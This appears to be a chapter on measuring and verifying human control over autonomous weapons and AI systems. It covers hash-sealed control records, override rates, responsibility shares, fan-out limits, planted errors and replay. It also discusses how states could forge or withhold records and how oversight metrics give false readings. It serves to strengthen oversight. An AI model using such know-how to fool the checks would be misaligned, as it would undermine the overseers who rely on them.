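The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Instead of asking whether a weapon could act alone, inspectors would check whether a person had controlled it in particular attacks. In outline, the scheme works like this:

1. During each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands she gave and when, and who was responsible.
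2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one frame of the video would produce a completely different code.
3. The state keeps the record secret and promptly gives the code to the treaty organisation.
4. If someone later questions an attack, the organisation asks for that record.
5. Inspectors recompute the code. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the state submitted the code, and they can examine whether a person chose the target.

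A typical hash is 64 characters long however long the video is, so a military that made 1,000 attacks a day would submit only about 64,000 characters. Inspectors wouldn't need to open many records either. If a fraction f of the attacks lacked real human control and inspectors opened n records at random, their chance of finding at least one such attack would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 5%, opening 60 records gives a 95% chance, and if f is 1%, it takes about 300. These numbers hardly change whether a state has made ten thousand attacks or a million.

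The calculation assumes that the state submits a code for every attack. A state that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could submit no codes for them. The organisation would need a separate list of attacks, drawn from satellite images, witnesses and wreckage, to compare with the codes. It could then ask the state about any attack that had no code. The state might reply that the attack was not its own, which is often hard to disprove in a war where both sides use similar drones.

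Secrecy is a serious objection, but the scheme deals with much of it. The code reveals nothing useful about the video. The number and timing of codes could reveal how busy a unit was, but a state could avoid this by combining a day's records under one code. The main difficulty is when inspectors ask to open a record, because the video may show how well a sensor works or where a unit was. States might accept inspection after a delay of some months, or by inspectors from a neutral country, though a delay could let an illegal practice continue for longer.

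Forgery is a harder problem. A matching code proves that nobody changed the record after submitting its code, but not that the record was true. A state could let software choose a target and then have a soldier press a button while a computer recorded the press. Tamper-resistant recorders and a deadline of a few minutes for submitting codes would make such records harder to fake, especially for thousands of attacks. However, an honest unit might miss the deadline during jamming.

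A genuine record can also show that human control was only nominal. If an officer approves a target after two seconds without opening the intelligence behind it, the attack would still be legal under a treaty that required only a human decision. But inspectors could see from the record how long the officer took and what was on the screen, which is far more than outsiders have been able to see in the dispute over Lavender.

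Better recorders at the control station cannot show what a lost weapon did after its link failed, because the station's record ends there. If a pilot locks onto one vehicle and the drone switches to another after jamming cuts the link, the station will have recorded only the pilot's proper choice of the first vehicle. A recorder on the drone could capture the switch, but an explosion would probably destroy it, and the enemy might recover one that survived. Encryption would keep its contents from both the enemy and investigators.

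Since 2013 some of the necessary technology has become more common. CSIS mentions companies building tools that trace how an AI model reached a decision, which could add a record of the software's part in an attack to the record of the operator's. The American directive already requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, so the Pentagon may have to keep some suitable records. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could begin sealing its records and depositing the codes with a neutral body. If someone accused it of an autonomous attack, it could then offer evidence that predated the accusation.

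## Measuring whether a human still has control

A sealed record can preserve what an operator saw and when she pressed a button, but someone still has to analyse thousands of such records to work out whether she affected the outcome. An organisation can calculate some measures of her influence from its ordinary logs, but has to run tests to get others. All of these measures can mislead, and the easiest to collect are among the most misleading.

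### Override rates

The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the operator rejects or changes. If an operator overrides 50 of 10,000 recommendations, the rate is 0.5%. At least two very different situations could produce that rate.

| | Every error caught | A fifth of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 50 | 40 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 10 |
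| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 170 |

The operator in the right-hand column missed 160 errors and overrode ten correct recommendations. Nobody could tell her from the perfect operator by the override rate alone, and carmakers' takeover reports have the same weakness.

To tell the two cases apart, the organisation has to look for errors among the recommendations the operator accepted. It could draw 500 of them at random and give them to reviewers who see the original evidence but not the machine's answer or the operator's. The reviewers would find around eight errors in the right-hand case, where about 1.6% of accepted recommendations are wrong, and none in the left-hand case.

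Random checks need very large samples when errors are rare. If a random sample of 500 accepted recommendations contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or some 60 missed errors among the 9,950 accepted. The operator who caught 50 errors would then have caught fewer than half.

Reviewers also need a way to know the right answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so reviewers may need to see the steps that led to each output.

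### How much the person adds

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a measure of how much a person contributes to the outcome. The measure is based on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice that is already certain has none.

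Let Y be the machine's classification of each case and X the person's final choice. The person's share of responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will choose, H(Y) is the uncertainty about what the machine will recommend, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the pair. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the person's choice once the machine's recommendation is known. Her share is zero if she always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if her choices are unrelated to its recommendations.

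Suppose a machine classifies 100 objects and an operator then decides whether to attack each one.

| | Operator attacks | Operator holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Machine classifies as a target | 45 | 5 |
| Machine classifies as not a target | 5 | 45 |

The operator and the machine each choose each option half the time, so H(X) and H(Y) are both one bit. The four combinations of their choices have a joint uncertainty of 1.47 bits. The operator's share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47%, although she disagreed with the machine in only ten of the 100 cases. If she had disagreed in one case, her share would be about 8%.

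The measure describes influence, which a person can have without good judgement. An operator who tossed a coin each time would score 100%. One who studied every case and independently reached the same answers as an excellent machine would score zero, because her answers added nothing to the machine's. In the override example, if the machine recommended "yes" and "no" equally often and the overrides were evenly split, both operators would score about 4.5%. The measure is therefore no better than the override rate at distinguishing the operator who caught every error from the one who caught a fifth of them.

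The formula also fails when the operator sees only one kind of recommendation. A coding agent that asks "may I run this?" always recommends yes, so its recommendation removes no uncertainty about the user's answer. The formula then gives a share of 100% to a user who refuses one command in 1,000, and no result for a user who refuses none. Anyone applying it to an approval queue would have to include the actions that the software had already rejected, or use a risk score instead of the recommendation.

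### What happened in the laboratory

The model predicts how much a perfectly rational operator should contribute if she knows how good the machine is. Her share falls as the machine's sensitivity, its ability to tell targets from things that resemble them, increases. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, her share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and nearly to zero when it is three times hers.

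Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these predictions with the behaviour of 60 students, who played factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a batch of intact items or a batch of defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green square showed how a machine had classified the item. Every student worked with two machines, a weaker one that classified 69% of items correctly and a better one that classified 87% correctly. The rectangles were harder to tell apart for half the students, whose own ability matched the weaker machine's, and easier for the rest, whose ability matched the better machine's.

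| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Better | 12% | 46% |
| Better | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Better | Better | 47% | 60% |

The students clicked "Accept" or "Reject" on every item, and the machine could not overrule them, so an outside observer would have seen a human making every decision. Yet a weaker student who used the better machine sensibly would have contributed only 12% of the outcome.

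The weaker students contributed 46%, more than the model's recommended share, because they trusted what they saw too much. This extra influence lowered the combined performance of the students and the machine to the equivalent of getting about 84% of items right, slightly below the machine's 87% alone.

The students rated their own contribution fairly accurately, which suggests that an organisation could learn something about how much its operators contribute by asking them. But the students found out after every trial whether they had been right. A targeting officer may never find out, and so would have much less to base a rating on.

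The task in Douer and Meyer's experiment, which used rectangles, is also very different from work on battlefields and building sites. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for relying largely on theory and on controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and their study is open to that criticism. The experiment's numbers are best taken as evidence that the effect exists, since the same operator's share would differ in another job.

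The model also leaves out time. Under its assumptions, an operator whose consent the machine needs can have the same share as one who has only a veto. On a Patriot battery, the two arrangements differ a great deal while the operator is still deciding, because the battery can fire in that time if she has only a veto. Equal shares therefore don't show that the arrangements are equivalent.

For continuous steering, the nearest counterpart is the gap between what the person commands and what the software would have done. In *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021) recorded both while 16 people drove a robotic wheelchair through obstacle courses. In one mode, the chair gave equal weight to the joystick and the software. Measures of how the person's and software's commands interacted, including how far they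 disagreed, were the most useful for predicting when the level of autonomy should change. A remote-driving company could record the same two things, but a small gap might mean either that the driver agreed with the software or that she had stopped steering against it.

### How many machines one person can supervise

An organisation can also ask whether its operators have enough attention to go round. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. The interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The greatest number of identical machines one person can handle, which researchers call fan-out, is

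neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can run for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle at most six machines (10 / 2 + 1). While one machine runs by itself, the operator has time to attend to five others.

This calculation works only if the machines need attention one at a time. Six machines that each need attention for two minutes in every twelve already keep the operator busy all the time. If their requests arrive independently, two or more machines will need her at once at least 26% of the time, and those that wait add to the backlog. A power cut or a burst of jamming that affects every machine can make all six need her at once, whatever the average demand.

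*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each machine in the example waits three minutes before the operator gets to it, the limit falls to three, or 10 / (2 + 3) + 1.

In one simulation, 12 people each supervised four attack drones, with one of four levels of software support. Drones spent an average of 35 seconds queuing for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds needing help without the operator realising it. Including these waits cut the estimated limit on how many drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%. The estimate fell by 36% even with the most automated software, which let the drones arm and fire by themselves unless the operator vetoed it. People given a tool that suggested schedule changes became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track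 of the drones.

Three people per version is too few for precise figures, but a larger body of research supports setting the limit lower. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should have four machines, which would keep her busy 67% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence, from simulations of several operators working together, that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

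The operator may also misjudge how long she can leave a machine alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can look after itself from the time a person thinks it can. The two most common versions of the formula combine these, and both overestimated the number of robots people managed in their study. If a machine is safe alone for four minutes and its operator returns every ten, it goes unsupervised for six minutes when it needs her. A log that recorded only the length of her absences would show a neglect time of ten minutes.

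*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the feasible team is always at least as large as the formula's limit. The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as managing a machine. If a robot can sit idle for a few minutes without harm, adding a seventh may still get some extra work done. That reasoning applies better to a mining truck, which can stop, than to a drone that can't.

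A low average workload does not guarantee that a human has control. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person could support ten laboratory robots while busy only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long they can wait. Waymo's agents ran into this problem during the San Francisco power cut.

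### Time available and time needed

Time to decide is one of the NATO team's six dimensions of control, and an organisation can put a number on it:

margin = time available − (time to notice + understand + decide + act + signal delay)

The share of cases in which an operator would be too late to veto an action is a better measure than her average time to spare. Suppose she has 30 seconds to veto an action. If she needs an average of eight seconds to notice it, twelve to understand it, five to decide and two to respond, and the link adds one, she has two seconds to spare. But if her total time typically varies by about ten seconds either way, she will be too late roughly four times in ten.

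Cummings and Mitchell gave people 30 seconds to veto the most automated drones. Across all versions of their simulation, people took an average of 82 seconds to send a solution to a drone in difficulty after selecting it. Replanning a route takes longer than pressing "veto", so the comparison doesn't prove that the 30-second window was too short, but it shows why designers should measure how long people need and then choose a deadline.

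The time available to intervene usually comes from the machine's logs or design. The time an operator needs has to be measured in unannounced drills under a normal workload, because someone waiting for a single alarm will respond much faster than someone watching six machines. Approval times from everyday work are a poor substitute, since a person who clicks without looking appears to have plenty of time to spare. It is better to time people when they correctly detect a planted error, and to let them continue past the usual deadline so that the figures include slow but correct responses.

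### Planting errors

Airports have faced the problem of rare errors for decades. A screener may inspect X-ray images for years without seeing a bomb, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional.

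Because the airport knows where every fictional threat is, it can calculate the share each screener detects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Average detection was below 90% for the first two and a half years and then rose further.

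In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items, a lower rate than for the projected images. But screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests. For someone one standard deviation above average on the images, the odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher, which corresponds to roughly 85% instead of 79%. The projected images were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but the scores overstated how many real threats they would find.

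A fair comparison takes many images. About 100 per screener were enough for a first indication while the test was still hard. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, required an average of 214 images per screener to meet the usual minimum standard. If a drone unit planted errors in 3% of the 100 recommendations each operator handled daily, working five days a week, it would need about seven weeks to reach 100 errors per operator and over three months to reach 214.

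Some planted images are too easy to spot because they look artificial. For example, a bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six. The study tested 83 screeners on 600 images and estimated that, without the poorly aligned ones, the share of threats missed at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. That distortion is small, but a crude error planted among software's otherwise convincing suggestions could be much easier to spot than a badly drawn bomb.

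Planted errors can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes airport data in which detection under high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster. An annual examination in a quiet room would not show this decline.

The test also changes the performance it measures, because frequent fictional threats keep screeners expecting to find something. Performance might fall if the airport switched them off. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious image contains no fictional threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. They recommend keeping the covert tests for this reason, and because those tests also cover hand searches.

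The screening data had no usable record of false alarms. A screener who flagged every bag would score 100% if only detection were measured. An organisation testing a targeting officer or a programmer should therefore include difficult cases in which the machine is right, and count how often the person wrongly refuses. Planted errors must also be harmless, as they were in Anthropic's test.

### Replaying decisions without the person

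A planted error tests whether someone can notice a problem, while a replay estimates whether her actions changed real outcomes. The organisation would need to save each case's inputs, the software version, the settings and everything the operator did. It could then proceed as follows:

1. Run the case again with the operator's actions included, to check that the replay reproduces what happened.
2. Run it without those actions.
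3. Compare the two outcomes, and have someone judge which was better.

Suppose an operator changes the outcome in 30 of 1,000 cases, improving 24 and worsening six. She affects 3% of outcomes, with a net improvement in 1.8% of cases. This measure is similar to the figure on remote sessions that Waymo withheld from Senator Markey.

The second step requires a decision about what "without the person" means. If a strike needs an officer's consent, removing her would stop every strike and make her seem to have complete control, so she should be compared with a system that approves everything automatically. If she has a veto instead, she should be compared with a system in which no strike is vetoed. It also matters whether the comparison removes choices made beforehand. Removing the people who watch a Mars rover's progress would change nothing during a drive, but removing the forbidden zones they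 had drawn might change the route completely.

Replay works best for decisions that end quickly, such as whether to approve a payment or a command. In traffic, if a car brakes a second later, everyone around it reacts differently, and a simulator has to estimate how. Some software also gives different answers to the same input. If two identical runs without the operator differ in 2% of cases, a 3% difference between runs with and without her is little evidence of her influence, so the organisation should repeat each run several times.

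An average share of responsibility is of limited use for a single past event. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) developed separate measures for a person's contribution to a single interaction. Their 2018 paper discusses another model, which gives each person a share of 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change before that person's choice decided the outcome.

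If one officer's refusal would have stopped a strike, N is zero and her share is 1. If stopping it took two refusals out of three and all three officers approved, one colleague would have had to refuse before an officer's own refusal mattered, so N is 1 and each officer's share is one-half. An officer who follows every recommendation without reading it can score 1 by this method because she had the power to stop the strike, and zero by the information measure because she made so little use of that power. Neither score shows whether she had enough time or information to use it well.

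### Noticing gradual change

Drift has to be measured against a fixed baseline because each month resembles the one before. Suppose the share of planted errors that operators catch falls by one percentage point a month. An alarm that sounds when the share drops five points from one month to the next will never go off, even though the share will have fallen by 24 points after two years.

An organisation should choose the baseline, the threshold and the response before it sees any results, because managers who choose the threshold afterwards can pick one that the unit has already met. The organisation might decide, for instance, that if operators detect fewer than 70% of planted errors, each will supervise half as many machines until a retest.

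The threshold also has to allow for chance. If detection falls from 80% to 70% between two tests of 200 planted errors each, a difference that large would arise only about 2% of the time if nothing had changed, compared with about a quarter of the time for tests of 50 errors each.

Control should be rechecked after any change to the software, the default settings, the number or experience of the staff, or the number of machines each person supervises, as well as on fixed dates, because important changes often come between those dates. Five months before the crash in Tempe, Uber cut its test crews from two people to one, and a software update can change a default overnight. Boardman and McNeish also recommend reassessing control when an organisation combines systems it had approved separately. An operator who had time for a drone's alerts may not have enough once a second program starts sending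 her targets.

The timing of the baseline also affects the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and later drifted back. A baseline from the first months would have exaggerated the tool's lasting influence. Douer and Meyer assume stable behaviour in their formula, and they advise recalculating it at intervals to check whether behaviour has settled. Bainbridge's warning about lost skills also applies to a baseline set by people who used to do the job by hand.

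Test material also becomes less useful over time. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection rose over the four years, and they could not determine whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the test became a less reliable measure of the differences between them. By the last half-year, it took 189 images to reach the reliability that 93 had given at the start. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when average detection nears 90%. That makes the test more sensitive, but a lower score afterwards may only mean that the images are harder. Keeping a small secret set of unchanged images alongside the new ones would help to show whether the screeners had become worse at detection or the test had become harder.

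### When less intervention is better

A fall in human influence is sometimes an improvement. The weaker students in Douer and Meyer's experiment would have done better by following the good machine every time. In the override example, the operator's 50 interventions prevented 40 errors but replaced ten right answers with wrong ones. She was still useful overall, unless a mistaken override did more than four times as much harm as a machine error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks that people introduce among those that good oversight should reduce.

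Combining a person with a machine can also make the person's decisions worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. An organisation therefore needs to test the machine alone, the person alone, and the two together on the same cases. If the pair does worse than the machine alone, more overrides are unlikely to help, but better information or a different division of work might.

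Average results can still undervalue the person. Someone who changes nothing in 9,990 cases but prevents disasters in ten others has very little influence by most of these measures, yet may be well worth employing. Planting errors that resemble those disasters is a fairer way to test her than reviewing the daily log. Average results can also hide the fact that a machine that outperforms people in ordinary conditions may do worse than people in conditions its designers never tested.

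Douer and Meyer think that future weapons will "almost certainly" outperform people at many critical tasks, including telling combatants from non-combatants. Their experiments with rectangles do not support this prediction. Their warning about moral crumple zones, the people who take the blame for outcomes they barely affected, is more persuasive. A society may still want a person to make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. In that case, her low influence is a fault because she is not making the decision reserved for her.

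| Measure | Who can observe it | Main false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The organisation, and regulators who can demand its logs | Taking a low rate as proof of either a good machine or a careless operator |
| Share of errors caught | Reviewers with access to the original evidence | Counting errors that the reviewers also missed as correct decisions |
| Responsibility share | Anyone with separate records of the machine's and the person's choices | Mistaking random disagreement for judgement |
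| Machines per person | The organisation, and often outsiders using staffing figures | Assuming that an average workload rules out simultaneous alarms |
| Time margin | The organisation through drills, and investigators with detailed logs | Taking quick, careless approval as a sign of time to spare |
| Planted errors | The organisation, or a regulator that supplies the tests | Assuming that people who spot artificial errors will spot real ones as often |
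| Replay without the person | Usually only the maker or user of the software | Treating a simulator's guess as what would have happened |
| Change from a baseline | The organisation, and regulators who hold the original results | Mistaking an easier or more familiar test for better supervision |
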